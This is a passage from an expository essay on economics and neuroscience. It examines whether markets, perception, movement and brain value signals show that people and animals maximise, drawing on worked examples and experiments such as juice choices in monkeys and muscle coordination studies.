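where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are their discount factors and $k$ depends on their initial wealth. If they are equally patient and only Ann's beliefs are correct, $P_A/P_B$ almost certainly grows without limit. An extra unit must therefore become far more valuable to Bob than to Ann. With a limited supply of goods, an extra unit can't become worthless to Ann, so Bob's consumption has to fall towards zero.

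For example, suppose Ann and Bob bet on a fair coin, but Bob thinks heads has a 75 per cent chance. Ann assigns a probability of 1/4 to a head followed by a tail, while Bob assigns it $3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/16$, which is three-quarters as much. If they start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility, his consumption after 50 heads and 50 tails is $(3/4)^{50}$ of hers, or less than a millionth.

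Bob can survive if he is more patient than Ann. Suppose he thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance, and his discount factor is 0.98 while hers is 0.95. Over one head and one tail, his mistake multiplies his consumption relative to hers by 0.96, but his patience multiplies it by $(0.98/0.95)^2 \approx 1.064$. Together they raise it by about 2 per cent, so Ann's consumption eventually falls towards zero.

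Small mistakes may also survive for a long time. If Bob thinks heads has a 51 per cent chance and is exactly as patient as Ann, it takes about 3,500 tosses for his consumption to fall to half of hers. Blume and Easley also showed that mistaken traders can survive indefinitely, and even drive out accurate ones, when people can't bet on every event. For example, Bob might save more because he wrongly expects hard times, while Ann has no way to profit from his mistake.

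The model assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, so its results are about which beliefs survive, not whether maximisers do. Markets also put much less pressure on shoppers than on traders. A shopper who makes inconsistent choices between fruits gets less for her money, but she still receives her next wage.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Orderly markets might seem to show that most people maximise anyway. In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker pointed out that budgets alone can produce some of this order. Imagine a shopper who spends all her money, $m$, on oranges and apples, and picks every point on her budget line with equal probability. If an orange costs $p$, she buys somewhere between 0 and $m/p$ of them. On average she buys

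$$\frac{1}{m/p}\int_0^{m/p} x\,dx = \frac{m}{2p}$$

With \$8 to spend, a shopper with no preferences buys 4 oranges on average when they cost \$1 each and 2 when they cost \$2, so her demand still slopes down.

Her demand curve for oranges still slopes down if someone gives her enough money to make up for the higher price. When both fruits cost \$1, her average basket contains 4 oranges and 4 apples. If oranges go up to \$2, the same basket costs \$12. With \$12, she buys only 3 oranges on average.

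On average, a large group of random shoppers would spend half their money on each fruit, just as someone would who maximised the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples. Their average purchases would therefore satisfy GARP, although many of the individual shoppers' purchases wouldn't. With the two budgets from the fruit example (\$8 a day, with prices of \$2 and \$1 that swap overnight), a random shopper contradicts herself one time in nine. The worm experiment also tested averages, which is another reason to be careful with it.

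Becker's model isn't a complete theory of demand. In the model, doubling a good's price always halves average purchases, but a real household probably buys nearly as much salt after its price doubles. Economists still need to know something about what people want to predict how strongly demand responds to price. But that demand curves slope down is very weak evidence that people maximise.

### Random traders

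Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder did something similar for auctions in 1993. They programmed "zero-intelligence" traders to make random offers, and measured what share of the possible gain from trade the traders achieved. For example, suppose two buyers would pay up to \$10 and \$6 for a good, and two sellers could supply it for \$2 and \$8. The largest possible total gain is \$8, when the \$10 buyer trades with the \$2 seller and the others don't trade. If the \$10 buyer instead trades with the \$8 seller, and the \$6 buyer with the \$2 seller, the total gain is \$6, so the market is 75 per cent efficient.

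When the traders could make offers that would lose them money, efficiency averaged about 78 per cent across five markets. When Gode and Sunder prevented them from trading at a loss, it rose to about 99 per cent, compared with about 98 per cent for human traders. The rule against losses also let buyers who valued the good more make higher random offers, so they tended to trade first.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that efficient trading doesn't guarantee competitive prices. They argued that random traders' prices average close to the competitive level only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Suppose many sellers have costs of \$50, and a few buyers would each pay up to \$100. Competition should push the price down to about \$50. But random sellers don't deliberately undercut each other, so their prices will be scattered between \$50 and \$100. The market can still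 be 100 per cent efficient, because every trade creates a gain of \$50 whatever the price.

Cliff and Bruten therefore designed traders that raised or lowered their profit margins in response to recent offers, and these did reach competitive prices. The traders had to adapt, but they used a simple learning rule and didn't work out the best possible offer.

### When everyone maximises

Since orderly markets don't imply maximisers, we might ask whether maximisers imply orderly markets. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that they imply surprisingly little. Their theorem concerns an economy's excess demand, $z(p)$, which is the amount of each good that people want at prices $p$ minus the amount they own. If everyone has continuous, convex preferences and wants more of every good, excess demand changes continuously with prices and stays the same if all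 prices rise in proportion. It also satisfies

$$p\cdot z(p) = 0$$

because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth. The theorem says that, leaving aside prices close to zero, there are no other restrictions. For any function with these three properties, we can find an economy of perfectly consistent maximisers that has it as its excess demand, with no more people than goods.

Almost anything is possible because a change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer. For example, suppose a farmer owns 10 kilos of tea and always consumes equal weights of tea and milk. Milk costs \$1 a kilo. If tea also costs \$1, she wants 5 kilos of each. If tea goes up to \$2, her stock is worth \$20 and a kilo of each costs \$3, so she wants about 6.7 kilos of tea. She wants more tea at the higher price because the increase has made her richer. Economists can rule this out for one person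 by imagining that someone adjusts her income to offset this gain, but in a real market nobody does that for everyone.

Arrow and Debreu had proved that some set of prices balances supply and demand. The later theorem means that individual maximisation doesn't guarantee that there is only one such set, or that prices will return to it after a disturbance. Economists usually need further assumptions to predict how a new tax will affect a whole economy.

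The theorem relies on our being free to invent everyone's tastes and possessions. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that maximisation has testable consequences for market prices if we can also observe what each person owns. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand showed that total demand slopes down if people with the same income buy the same things and incomes are distributed in a certain way. In his model, as in Becker's, much of the order in the market comes from people's budgets.

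## Are optimal models of perception and movement tested or fitted?

Neuroscientists also use maximisation to explain how people see and move, though they usually describe it as minimising a loss, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Bayesian observer models infer the state of the world from noisy senses, and optimal control models find the muscle commands that reach a target with the least loss. A good fit is stronger evidence for such a model if researchers measured its components beforehand than if they chose them to match the behaviour they wanted to explain.

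### A shifted cursor

A Bayesian observer has a prior (how probable it takes each state of the world to be before it receives a sensory signal), a likelihood (how probable each signal is in each state of the world) and a loss function (how bad each size and kind of error is). It uses the signal to update the prior, then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss.

In 2004 Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, asked people to reach for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor stood for the hand, but a computer shifted it sideways by an amount that varied from trial to trial, with an average of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, people briefly saw the cursor as a clear dot or a blurred cloud, or didn't see it at all. If the average shift is $\mu$ and the cursor seems to have shifted by $x$, the best estimate of the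 shift is

$$\hat s = \frac{\sigma_v^2\,\mu + \sigma_p^2\,x}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $\sigma_v$ that of the visual error. Suppose that the cursor seems to have shifted by 2 cm. If the visual error also has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best estimate is 1.5 cm. With a blurrier cloud and a visual error of 1 cm, it is 1.2 cm, which is closer to the average.

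People behaved much like this, relying more on the average shift when they saw the cursor less clearly. They saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with the clear dot, so they couldn't have learned by trial and error how to respond to each cloud. The experimenters had chosen the distribution of shifts themselves, so they didn't have to infer the prior from the responses. They didn't have to know the loss function either, because the probabilities were symmetrical around a single peak, which makes the same estimate best whether people want to minimise squared errors, minimise absolute errors or hit the target as often as possible. The experiment therefore tested whether people combine the two sources of information well.

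### Why quadratic costs are popular

An optimal controller has to plan several steps ahead. Suppose a hand is 4 cm from a target and can move three times. The cost is the sum of the squared movements, which represents effort, plus the square of the distance left at the end. We can work backwards from the last movement. With one movement left and a remaining distance $x$, we choose the movement $u$ that minimises $u^2 + (x-u)^2$, so the best movement is $x/2$ and the lowest cost is $x^2/2$. With two left, we minimise $u^2 + (x-u)^2/2$, so the best movement is $x/3$ and the lowest cost is $x^2/3$. With three left, the best movement is $x/4$. The hand therefore moves 1 cm each time and stops 1 cm short of the target.

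This is easy because the lowest cost is a multiple of $x^2$ at every stage. Random disturbances of a fixed size don't complicate it, since they add the same amount to the expected cost of every movement. If the senses are noisy too, but the noise is Gaussian, the controller can estimate its position by a weighted average, as in the cursor experiment. Engineers call this combination of linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise LQG control. If the cost depended on the fourth power of the final distance instead of its square, we would have to solve a cubic equation just to find the last movement, and the earlier ones would be harder still.

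Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, called LQG control the only framework then available that could solve such problems efficiently. He also called it unrealistic, because limbs don't obey linear equations, people's costs are unlikely to be quadratic for errors of every size, and muscle noise grows with the force produced. He extended the method to include noise that grows with force. He had good reason to want accurate solutions. If a modeller only approximates the best movement and people move differently, the approximation may be wrong, or the assumed cost, or the idea that people optimise at all.

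*Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) used a model of this kind to argue that people correct only the errors that interfere with their task. In one experiment, people moved a hand through either 5 or 21 targets along a similar path. With 5 targets, the model predicted that the hand's position would vary more between the targets than at them, and it did. A rival model, in which the brain plans a path and corrects any departure from it, predicted more variation everywhere in the faster condition, but did not predict the difference between positions at the targets and positions between them.

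Some of the agreement came from fitting. Todorov and Jordan adjusted the noise until the overall variability roughly matched their experiments. That match is therefore no evidence for the model, though the match in where the hand varied most is good evidence. They also chose the weight on effort, using 0.002 in six simulations and 0.00002 in four others with a different model of the arm. If the weight is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all, so they kept it small enough to avoid unrealistic undershooting. For the 5-target movement, they took the total duration from the data, and the model then predicted that people would pass the intermediate targets after 460, 750 and 1,050 milliseconds. The observed times were 400, 720 and 1,040.

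The theory's prediction was less clear when the feedback changed. In an earlier experiment, distorted feedback had made straight movements look curved, and people had adapted by about 25 per cent. The model's cost function doesn't specify a path, so we might expect the model to predict no adaptation. Todorov and Jordan replied that the prediction depends on how the nervous system interprets the distortion, and that equally plausible assumptions about this lead to quite different predictions. If so, the experiment couldn't have counted against the theory.

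Researchers can also change the model's cost function. The task in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* scored only the final error, but people seemed to care about something else, so the paper adds a cost for adjusting a planned movement. Others have proposed costs based on mechanical work, metabolic energy, muscular effort and comfort, and *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* reports no consensus on which to include.

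### A snake or a stick?

Bayesian observers have a more basic problem. After seeing a signal $x$, the observer chooses the action $a$ with the lowest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,p(x\mid s)\,L(s,a)$$

where $p(s)$ is the prior probability of state $s$ and $L(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in that state. The prior and the loss appear only as a product. If we double the prior of one state and halve all its losses, the sums stay the same. We then have to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, but this multiplies every sum by the same number and doesn't affect the choice.

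Imagine a hiker who glimpses something thin on the path. Before weighing what she saw, she puts the chance of a snake at 20 per cent and the chance of a stick at 80 per cent. Failing to jump away from a snake carries a loss of 40, jumping away from a stick carries a loss of 10, and the right choice carries no loss. Since $0.2 \times 40 = 0.8 \times 10$, she jumps whenever a snake would be more likely than a stick to produce what she saw.

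Doubling the prior probability of a snake and halving the loss from failing to jump from one gives, after rescaling, probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and a loss of 20. The products are again equal, so a second hiker with this prior and these losses jumps at the same things. She thinks snakes are more common and less dangerous than the first hiker does, but we can't learn this by watching them walk.

An experimenter might separate them in a simulation by fining each hiker 10 for either mistake. The first hiker should then jump only if what she saw is at least four times as likely with a snake there as without one, and the second only if it is at least twice as likely. But this works only if the hikers care about nothing except the fines.

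In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem. One decision rule beats another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Wald showed that, under certain technical conditions, any rule that no other rule beats is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are.

This makes it easy to call behaviour optimal. Suppose we know that the hiker's losses are 40 and 10, and she jumps only when a snake is at least nine times as likely as a stick to have produced what she saw. She is optimal if she thinks that one shape in 37 is a snake. A hiker who never jumps is optimal if she thinks there are no snakes. The theorem still excludes some behaviour, such as jumping at things that look more like sticks while ignoring things that look more like snakes, because a different rule could save her from more snakes without making her jump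 at more sticks. But if we can choose the losses too, we can set them all to zero and make any behaviour optimal. Calling her optimal is then as empty as claiming that people maximise something. To learn whether she is optimal in any interesting sense, we need evidence about her prior and losses that doesn't come from the behaviour we are explaining.

### Varying the noise

Many models of perception prevent this exchange by assuming that the loss depends only on the size of the error, for example on its square. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, showed that a similar problem can remain. They studied tasks in which people report a quantity such as the tilt of a line. If every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, the responses reveal how precisely someone senses each tilt. But suppose that a model with prior $P_a$ and a loss equal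 to the error raised to the power $a$ fits her responses. A model with the power $b$ then fits equally well if its prior is

$$P_b(\theta) \propto P_a(\theta)\,J(\theta)^{(b-a)/4}$$

Here $J$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely she senses the tilt $\theta$. If she can detect changes half as large near the vertical as near the diagonal, $J$ is four times as high at the vertical. If her responses fit a squared loss and a prior in which all tilts are equally common, they would fit a sixth-power loss equally well, with a prior in which vertical lines are four times as common as diagonal ones.

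Different combinations of prior and loss function usually predict different changes in people's errors as the noise varies. Hahn and colleagues proved that two small noise levels are in principle enough to identify both for almost all models in the family they considered. They then reanalysed an experiment in which people saw striped patterns for between 20 milliseconds and a second. The full set of almost 10,000 trials favoured a loss proportional to about the eighth power of the error, which rises much more steeply than squared error. The inferred prior was nearly flat, like the distribution of tilts in the experiment. The inferred precision closely matched thresholds from separate research and the distribution of orientations in images. These comparisons are valuable because they use evidence other than the responses to which the model was fitted.

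One exception is a common model of how people judge time, which assumes that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the interval and that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Researchers cannot separate this model's prior from its loss, however many noise levels they test. Hahn and colleagues suggest first getting people used to a different distribution of intervals.

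Varying the noise also wouldn't help with the hikers, because it changes the likelihood but leaves the products of their priors and losses the same. The method works for tilts because it assumes that the loss from an error of a given size is the same at every tilt. It also assumes that people are Bayesian observers, so identifying the parts of the model doesn't show that they are.

### What people do about large errors

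In another experiment, published in 2004 as *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert measured how much people minded errors of different sizes. People aimed a virtual pea shooter whose shots scattered unevenly around the point of aim, so the best place to aim depended on how they weighed large errors against small ones. If three-quarters of the shots land 1 cm to the left of the aim and a quarter land 3 cm to the right, for example, someone who minimises squared error should aim straight at the target, because the average error is then zero. Someone who minimises absolute error should aim 1 cm to the right, so that three-quarters of the shots hit the target exactly.

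People fell between the two, with aims that fitted a loss equal to the error raised to the power 1.72. In this example, that means aiming about 0.3 cm to the right. The loss was roughly quadratic for small errors but grew more slowly for large ones, so squared error was a good approximation that gave large errors too much weight. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* acknowledges that modellers often assume squared error because it is simple. Körding and Wolpert still had to assume that people aimed as well as they could for some loss function, but a single function had to fit people's aims as the experimenters changed the scatter.

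Later work suggests that the loss function depends on the feedback people get. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) again shifted a cursor sideways, but drew the shifts from lopsided distributions, so that the average shift differed from the most common one. Thirty people each made 2,000 reaches and were told to hit the target. When they got no visual feedback during the reach, their corrections were on average within about 1 mm of the point that minimised squared error. For ten of them, hits on some trials also produced a pleasant sound and two Canadian cents, but this made no detectable difference.

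In a second experiment, people who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, which maximised their hits. People who could also see their errors kept minimising roughly squared error, although they repeatedly missed the target and lost money. Cashaback and colleagues mention experiments by Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues in which people reaching near a penalty area did learn to aim where they would earn most. So an experimenter who fines our hikers can't assume they will adopt the fines as their losses.

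### Cutting a virtual muscle

Another way to test optimality is to change the body and see whether people find the new best movement. *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) tested this with the wrist. People pushed against a device to move a cursor to 16 targets in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five muscles, and a computer calculated the force that this activity would normally produce. The researchers could then use the calculated force to control the cursor, which let them change a muscle's effect on the cursor without touching the muscle.

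The researchers made one muscle useless for the task in six people. A controller that minimised effort would gradually stop using that muscle, but the muscle's activity rose to almost three times its previous level and was still that high after 768 trials, about an hour and a half. People had learned to reach the targets by pushing in a different direction and with a different force, while activating their muscles in the combinations they normally used for that push. In a second experiment, the researchers made one muscle's effect on the cursor very noisy, and people kept using that muscle as much as before.

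Perhaps people were confused because the cursor no longer matched what they felt in their wrists. De Rugy and colleagues therefore temporarily damaged a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while forcibly stretching it. Its force fell by 15 to 72 per cent. A model that minimised the sum of squared muscle activities predicted that people would use the muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. Scaling up their old pattern of muscle activity explained 87 per cent of the variation in how that activity changed, while the optimal model explained 6 per cent.

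The nervous system might have been unable to produce the new patterns, so the last experiment required only patterns that people already used. Five people kept their palms facing down while controlling a cursor that responded as if their palms were facing up. Their muscle activity stayed closer to their usual palms-down pattern.

These results are good evidence against the idea that the brain keeps calculating the least effortful combination of muscles. They suggest that people move like a billiards player who has learned by practice rather than one who does the geometry. People adjusted quickly enough to reach the targets, so a general inability to learn doesn't explain why they kept wasting effort. But the experiments lasted only about two hours, and habits may improve over months. Todorov and Jordan had also warned in 2002 that people may optimise for their nervous system's estimate of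 what has happened, especially when a change is brief and unnatural. That could explain the results with the virtual muscle, but it is less convincing for the damaged muscle, which still sent normal sensory signals.

The experiments don't show that ordinary movements are inefficient, since years of practice could produce efficient movements without any such calculation. Todorov argued in *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control* that optimal models had explained more findings about movement than any other class of model. De Rugy and colleagues accept that such models can describe natural muscle activity, but point out that researchers who infer a cost function from some movements can't use the same movements to show that people minimise it.

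### Just-so stories

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis made a similar complaint about Bayesian models in general. They argued that modellers could alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that the models were unfalsifiable, and that the models rarely predicted data better than non-Bayesian alternatives. They also thought that many important constraints on the mind come from biology and evolutionary history rather than from what would be best for the task.

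In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained why moving patterns look slower at low contrast by assuming that people expect slow motion and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. In 2006 Peter Thompson and colleagues reported that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast. A preference for slow speeds doesn't predict this on its own, but a modeller can keep the observer optimal by changing the likelihood for fast patterns. Unless someone can measure the new likelihood separately, this change only fits the model to the result and doesn't test it.

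In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why and how researchers use these models, and hadn't compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. In their view, an optimal solution lets researchers explain behaviour by the purpose it serves (a teleological explanation). Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that researchers in practice treat a successful model as evidence that people are near optimal, although they must assume near-optimality to begin the analysis.

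Griffiths and colleagues have a point, because non-Bayesian models can have many adjustable parts too. But a purpose explains behaviour only if people would have behaved differently with a different purpose, and a modeller who chooses the prior and the loss after seeing the behaviour hasn't tested that. The first cursor experiment was a better test, because the experimenters fixed the prior in advance and varied the quality of the evidence.

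Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, proposed that researchers should stop concentrating on whether people are optimal. They should instead build detailed models of observers, including the sources of their mistakes, and test them across a wide range of tasks. This would help with the trade-off between priors and losses, because a prior estimated in one task would have to work in the next. It wouldn't help much if the modeller could choose a new prior for each task.

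An optimal model can be a useful benchmark if researchers don't explain away every departure from it. *How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?* compares how quickly people corrected their movements with the rate that would have made their endpoints least variable. People were close to the best rate in two conditions, but not in the third, where the feedback was least reliable. The researchers considered whether people had misjudged the feedback, but for their behaviour to be optimal, they would have had to overestimate one source of variance by a factor of more than 2 and underestimate another by a factor of more than 10. The researchers thought this unlikely, because other experiments suggest that people know the precision of their senses much better than that.

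## Does the brain compute a common value?

Because choices alone often can't show whether an animal computes values, neuroscientists have looked for a common currency in the brain. They have found many cells whose activity varies with value. It is much less clear whether those cells represent value itself, and whether choices depend on them.

### An exchange rate for juice

The best-known experiments follow a design that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published in 2006. A monkey chooses between two juices, A and B. Coloured squares on a screen show how much of each it can have, and it picks one by moving its eyes. It prefers A when the amounts are equal, but gives up A for enough B. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, describe such choices with the formula

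$$P(\text{choose B}) = \Phi\bigl(a_0 + a_1 \ln(q_B/q_A)\bigr)$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when $q_B/q_A = e^{-a_0/a_1}$. If $a_0 = -2.2$ and $a_1 = 2$, this ratio is 3, so one drop of A is worth three drops of B. The size of $a_1$ shows how consistent the monkey is. With these numbers it takes six drops of B over one of A about 92 per cent of the time. If both numbers were half as large, the exchange rate would be the same, but it would do so only 76 per cent of the time.

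The researchers then use the exchange rate to interpret recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex. In the main data set of Shi and colleagues, 183 cells followed the value of one juice on offer, 160 showed which juice the monkey chose, and 174 followed the value of whatever it chose. The third type is the best evidence for a common currency, because such a cell responds equally when the monkey chooses one drop of A or three drops of B, although the taste and the amount are different. A cell that follows only the offers of B might just be tracking how much B there is.

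Brain imaging has produced similar results in people. Sripada points to two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity rises with the value of what a person is offered, whether that is food, money, an attractive face or a moral outcome. This activity also helps predict how people trade one kind of good for another.

Sripada also gives an older argument, which he calls "How else?". A person who compares 20 goods without a common scale might need an exchange rate for each of the 190 pairs. With a common scale, she needs only 20 values. If one food makes her ill, she can lower one value instead of changing 19 exchange rates.

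This is a good reason to look for a common currency, but brains don't always use the most efficient method. Hayden and Niv point out that someone looking for a flat could compare rents, then sizes, then neighbourhoods, and take the flat that wins most often, without working out a total value for any flat. However, counting wins ignores how large each difference is, so it can't explain why the monkey gives up A for four drops of B but not for two.

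### What else could the cells be tracking?

Valuable things also attract attention, cause excitement and make animals act more vigorously. Hayden and Niv argue that any of these could make a cell's activity rise with value, and that experimenters can't control for all of them. For example, an animal can attend to something without looking at it.

They compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and judges those badly. It then advertises the site to other bees, competing for recruits with scouts from other sites. The strength of a scout's signal would correlate with the quality of the site, although no bee had worked out the site's full value. But each scout rates its site on a single scale, so a defender of the common currency view could cite the swarm as an example of it.

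Cells might also represent what an option is instead of what it is worth. Suppose an animal chooses among three rewards, and each cell responds to them with three unrelated levels of activity. Three levels can occur in six orders, one of which rises steadily with value and one of which falls steadily, so a third of the cells would by chance seem to track value. Hayden and Niv note that recordings contain cells of both kinds, along with many whose activity goes up and down irregularly as value rises.

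This worry is more serious for experiments with a few fixed rewards than for the juice experiments, in which the amounts vary a lot. A code for identity would be very unlikely to produce the same response to one drop of A and three of B, the same higher response to two of A and six of B, and so on.

The juice experiments can also largely rule out plans for eye movements as an explanation for the value signals. In some versions, Shi and colleagues show the two offers one after the other in the middle of the screen, and only later show where the monkey must look to choose. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared two regions in the same monkeys and found signals for the coming eye movement in the anterior cingulate but not in the orbitofrontal cortex, where cells combined the value of the juice with the effort needed to get it.

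### Cells that only drift

In other experiments, animals learn by trial and error which of two actions yields more reward. Researchers had reported that cells in the striatum represent the value of each action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that all these reports were vulnerable to at least one of two statistical problems.

The first is that learned values change slowly, and so does the activity of many cells. Two quantities that drift slowly often seem related when they aren't. Suppose that each has a correlation of 0.9 between one trial and the next. By a standard correction, 200 trials then contain only as much information about their relationship as

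$$200 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^2}{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 21$$

independent trials. With 200 independent trials, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.3 less than once in 10,000 times. With 21, it would do so almost one time in five.

The second problem is that a cell's activity may reflect something related to the values, such as how strongly the animal favours the left. Suppose a cell's activity reflects the value of going left minus the value of going right, and a researcher tests whether it is related to each value. If each test has an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting the relationship, exactly one test will succeed half the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the cell represents the value of a single action.

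Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed cells that earlier work had classified as action-value cells. They used a method that avoids these problems and found no evidence of action values. In reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* applied several stricter tests to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. Slow drift couldn't explain all of the action-value signals, but those signals were mixed with signals for other things. The first problem is less serious for the juice experiments, because the offers change randomly from trial to trial.

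### When the alternatives change

If cells represent an option's value on a fixed scale, their response to it shouldn't depend on what else is available. But in 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that orbitofrontal cells responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv argue that such cells represent a preference. A relative value is already the result of a comparison, so the brain can't have used it to make that comparison.

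Some later recordings look more like values on a fixed scale. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes orbitofrontal cells that respond to an option the same way whatever the alternative. But in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in turn and found that, once the second appeared, the activity of many cells varied with the difference in value between the two.

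Another explanation is that cells adjust to the range of values they encode. Suppose a cell can add at most 20 spikes a second to its resting rate. If the monkey is offered up to 5 drops of B, the cell can add 4 spikes a second for each drop, but if the monkey is offered up to 10, the cell can add only 2. If the brain simply compared firing rates, increasing the largest offer of B would make every drop of B seem less valuable. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so the brain must correct for the adjustment somewhere. This makes the common currency more complicated, but doesn't rule it out.

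Another form of adjustment is divisive normalisation, which Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, describe as a common computation in the cortex. A simple version gives option $i$, with value $v_i$, the response

$$R_i = \frac{K v_i}{\sigma + \sum_j v_j}$$

where $K$ and $\sigma$ are constants and the sum covers every option on offer. Let $K = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$. Two options worth 10 and 9 produce responses of 50 and 45. If we add a third option worth 8, the responses to the first two fall to about 36 and 32. The gap between them has shrunk, so random noise is more likely to hide it. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 5, the better option will produce the stronger response 84 per cent of the time without the third option, but only 76 per cent of the time with it.

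This kind of normalisation makes choices less accurate, but it can't reverse the average order of two options, since it divides both by the same number. To explain why a third option can favour one of the others, we need to assume that the brain normalises each attribute separately. For example, flat A might score 8 for location and 4 for size, while flat B scores 4 and 8. If the brain divides each score by the range of scores on offer and adds the results, both flats get 3. A decoy that scores 8 for location and 2 for size is no better than A on either attribute, but it widens the range of size scores from 4 to 6. Size differences then count for less, which puts A ahead of B, with $8/4 + 4/6 \approx 2.7$ against $4/4 + 8/6 \approx 2.3$.

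Hayden and Niv say that decoy effects are what we should expect if animals learn relative tendencies to choose options, rather than the options' values, but accept that models of value with range normalisation can also explain them. Decoy effects therefore can't settle whether the brain computes values.

### Do two small rewards add up?

Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. If cells represent value on a common scale, then two pictures each promising 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture promising 0.2 ml. The animal shouldn't have seen the pair before, because it could have learned to treat the pair as a single reward. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tried this.

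Cross and colleagues have since come close in a brain-imaging study of people. They asked 14 people how much they would pay for snacks, small household goods and pairs of these items. They then scanned each person over three days and more than 900 trials. People offered less for a pair than for its two items separately. On average, the price of a pair was about \$0.83 plus 73 per cent of the sum of the separate prices, so a pair of \$4 items would be worth about \$6.70, not \$8. The discount was larger when the two items were the same.

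Hayden and Niv's test may be too strict for larger rewards, because someone who has one mug may have little use for a second, and a perfect common currency would reflect this. A fairer test is whether a pair of items and a single item produce the same response when they are worth the same to someone.

The imaging results were mixed. In several prefrontal regions, a program that had learned to predict the value of single items from brain activity could also predict the value of pairs, and vice versa, which suggests that the brain represents both in a similar way. But in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity matched an item's value relative to other single items, or a pair's value relative to other pairs, better than it matched the price in dollars. A snack worth \$4 and a pair worth \$4 therefore don't seem to produce the same response there. One reason may be that people chose between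 each item or pair and a fixed sum equal to their median price for that category, so they never had to compare a pair with a single item. The difference between an option's value and the fixed sum explained the region's activity less well.

### Can we measure value without using choices?

Researchers infer values from choices, then look for cells whose activity matches those values. Hayden and Niv argue that this makes it impossible to tell a value cell from a preference cell. Suppose an experimenter gets people to choose one of two equally good snacks more often just by drawing their attention to it. A cell that then responds more to that snack might represent its value, if the value has risen, or only the new preference. We can't tell which without knowing whether the value changed, and we have only choices to measure it with. Hayden and Niv report that training like this changes activity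 in the orbitofrontal cortex, although it shouldn't change what the snacks are worth.

Shi and colleagues think that recordings from brain cells can solve this problem. When their monkeys saw two offers in turn, they tended to favour the second. The monkeys' choices would be the same whether a juice was worth more to them when it came second or they valued it equally and the bias arose later. But the cells that track the value of each offer showed no sign of the bias, which appeared only in cells involved in the comparison. The researchers conclude that the bias was a mistake and that the monkeys got less value because of it. The cells that track offer value also responded over a narrower range when the offers came in turn, which would explain why the monkeys' choices were less accurate.

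This reasoning assumes that the offer cells measure value, which Hayden and Niv doubt. The first thermometers had a similar problem, since nobody could check them against the true temperature, and people came to trust them partly because different kinds agreed. Treating the cells as a measure of value would be more reasonable if researchers could identify them in one task and use them to predict choices and mistakes in quite different tasks.

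### Switching cells off

Cells' activity can correlate with value without affecting choices, so researchers have also interfered with the cells. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. They made cells in the medial orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to green light, then used the light to silence those cells while the rats considered some of the offers.

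If the rats needed this region to compare flavours, silencing it should have made them choose more by number alone and moved their exchange rates towards one to one. Over 50 sessions, the average rate was 1.649 with the light off and 1.65 with it on. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats' choice curves also stayed just as steep, and their choices just as transitive. If a rat treats one banana pellet as worth 1.5 bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet as worth 2 chocolate ones, it should treat one banana pellet as worth about 3 chocolate ones. This was still roughly true with the light on.

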